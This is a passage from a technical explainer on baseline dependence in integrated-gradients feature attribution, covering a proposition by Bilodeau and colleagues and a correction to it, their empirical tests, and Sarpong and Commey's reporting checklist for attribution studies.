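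The theorem does not apply to a baseline inside the window. With a baseline of 0.95, the score would be positive if the output rises steadily and negative if it falls steadily. But this is close to using the gradient at the input, so the saturation problem returns. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can be used to infer how the output responds to sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods can fail even for changes that small.

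The results above are worst cases. To study how IG does on average, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. According to their proposition, if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1, IG's score has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25% and 50% of draws of a. The proposition as printed isn't quite right, because it also needs a condition on the average baseline. For n = 2, the slope is 2a − 1, and the table shows two sets of baselines that meet the printed condition.

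| Baselines | Score | Wrong sign when a is between | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 and 0.8, equally likely | 0.36a − 1 | 0.5 and 2.78 | 31% |
| 0.8 only | 0.36a − 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.56 | 2% |

The proposition does hold if the baselines average to zero. The correction shows that the choice of baseline can greatly affect average performance, even though no baseline outside the window improves the worst case.

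Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 examples per network. To measure the true behaviour, they ran the network on 20 copies of each example, with one feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing at identifying which direction raises the output and which features the output is sensitive to. On simple tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) could do better. On images, every method was close to random. Each image feature was a single pixel, which may affect the output too little for this to be a fair test of a whole heatmap.

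They also recommend using the procedure for finding the truth in practice. Once a user has said exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can answer the question directly. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem is narrower than that because it excludes methods that give up completeness, such as plain gradients.

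### Dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is mathematically necessary, because IG divides up f(x) − f(x'), which isn't defined until someone chooses x'. This is easy to prove for any complete method. The scores must add up to f(x) − f(x'), so if two baselines have different outputs, at least one score must change. Plain gradients avoid this dependence only because they don't divide up a total.

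They conclude that dependence on the baseline is a failure only when researchers don't state which baseline they used, or when they present attributions that depend on a setting as canonical. Otherwise, they call it "the correct behaviour". As a remedy, they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. Under the item on baselines, researchers should state the reference itself, such as zeros, an average or a blurred image. If they average over baselines, they should also give the distribution and the number of samples.

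To help readers interpret a baseline's results, researchers should also state whether the scores explain a logit or a probability, since a baseline that is neutral for one may not score zero for the other. They should specify whether a heatmap shows signed or absolute scores, the path, the number of steps, and the random seeds for methods that sample. In a worked example for a photograph, the baseline is a copy blurred with σ = 30, and the sum over 200 steps is within 1% of the sum over 2,000.

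A complete report lets another researcher reproduce the scores and see what comparison they are based on, but a badly chosen baseline can pass the checklist as easily as a good one. For images, Sarpong and Commey go further, calling the zero baseline "almost always wrong" and preferring a blurred or average image. That advice is hard to reconcile with their argument that different baselines answer different questions, since a black baseline can be right for measuring what the ink in a handwritten digit contributes.
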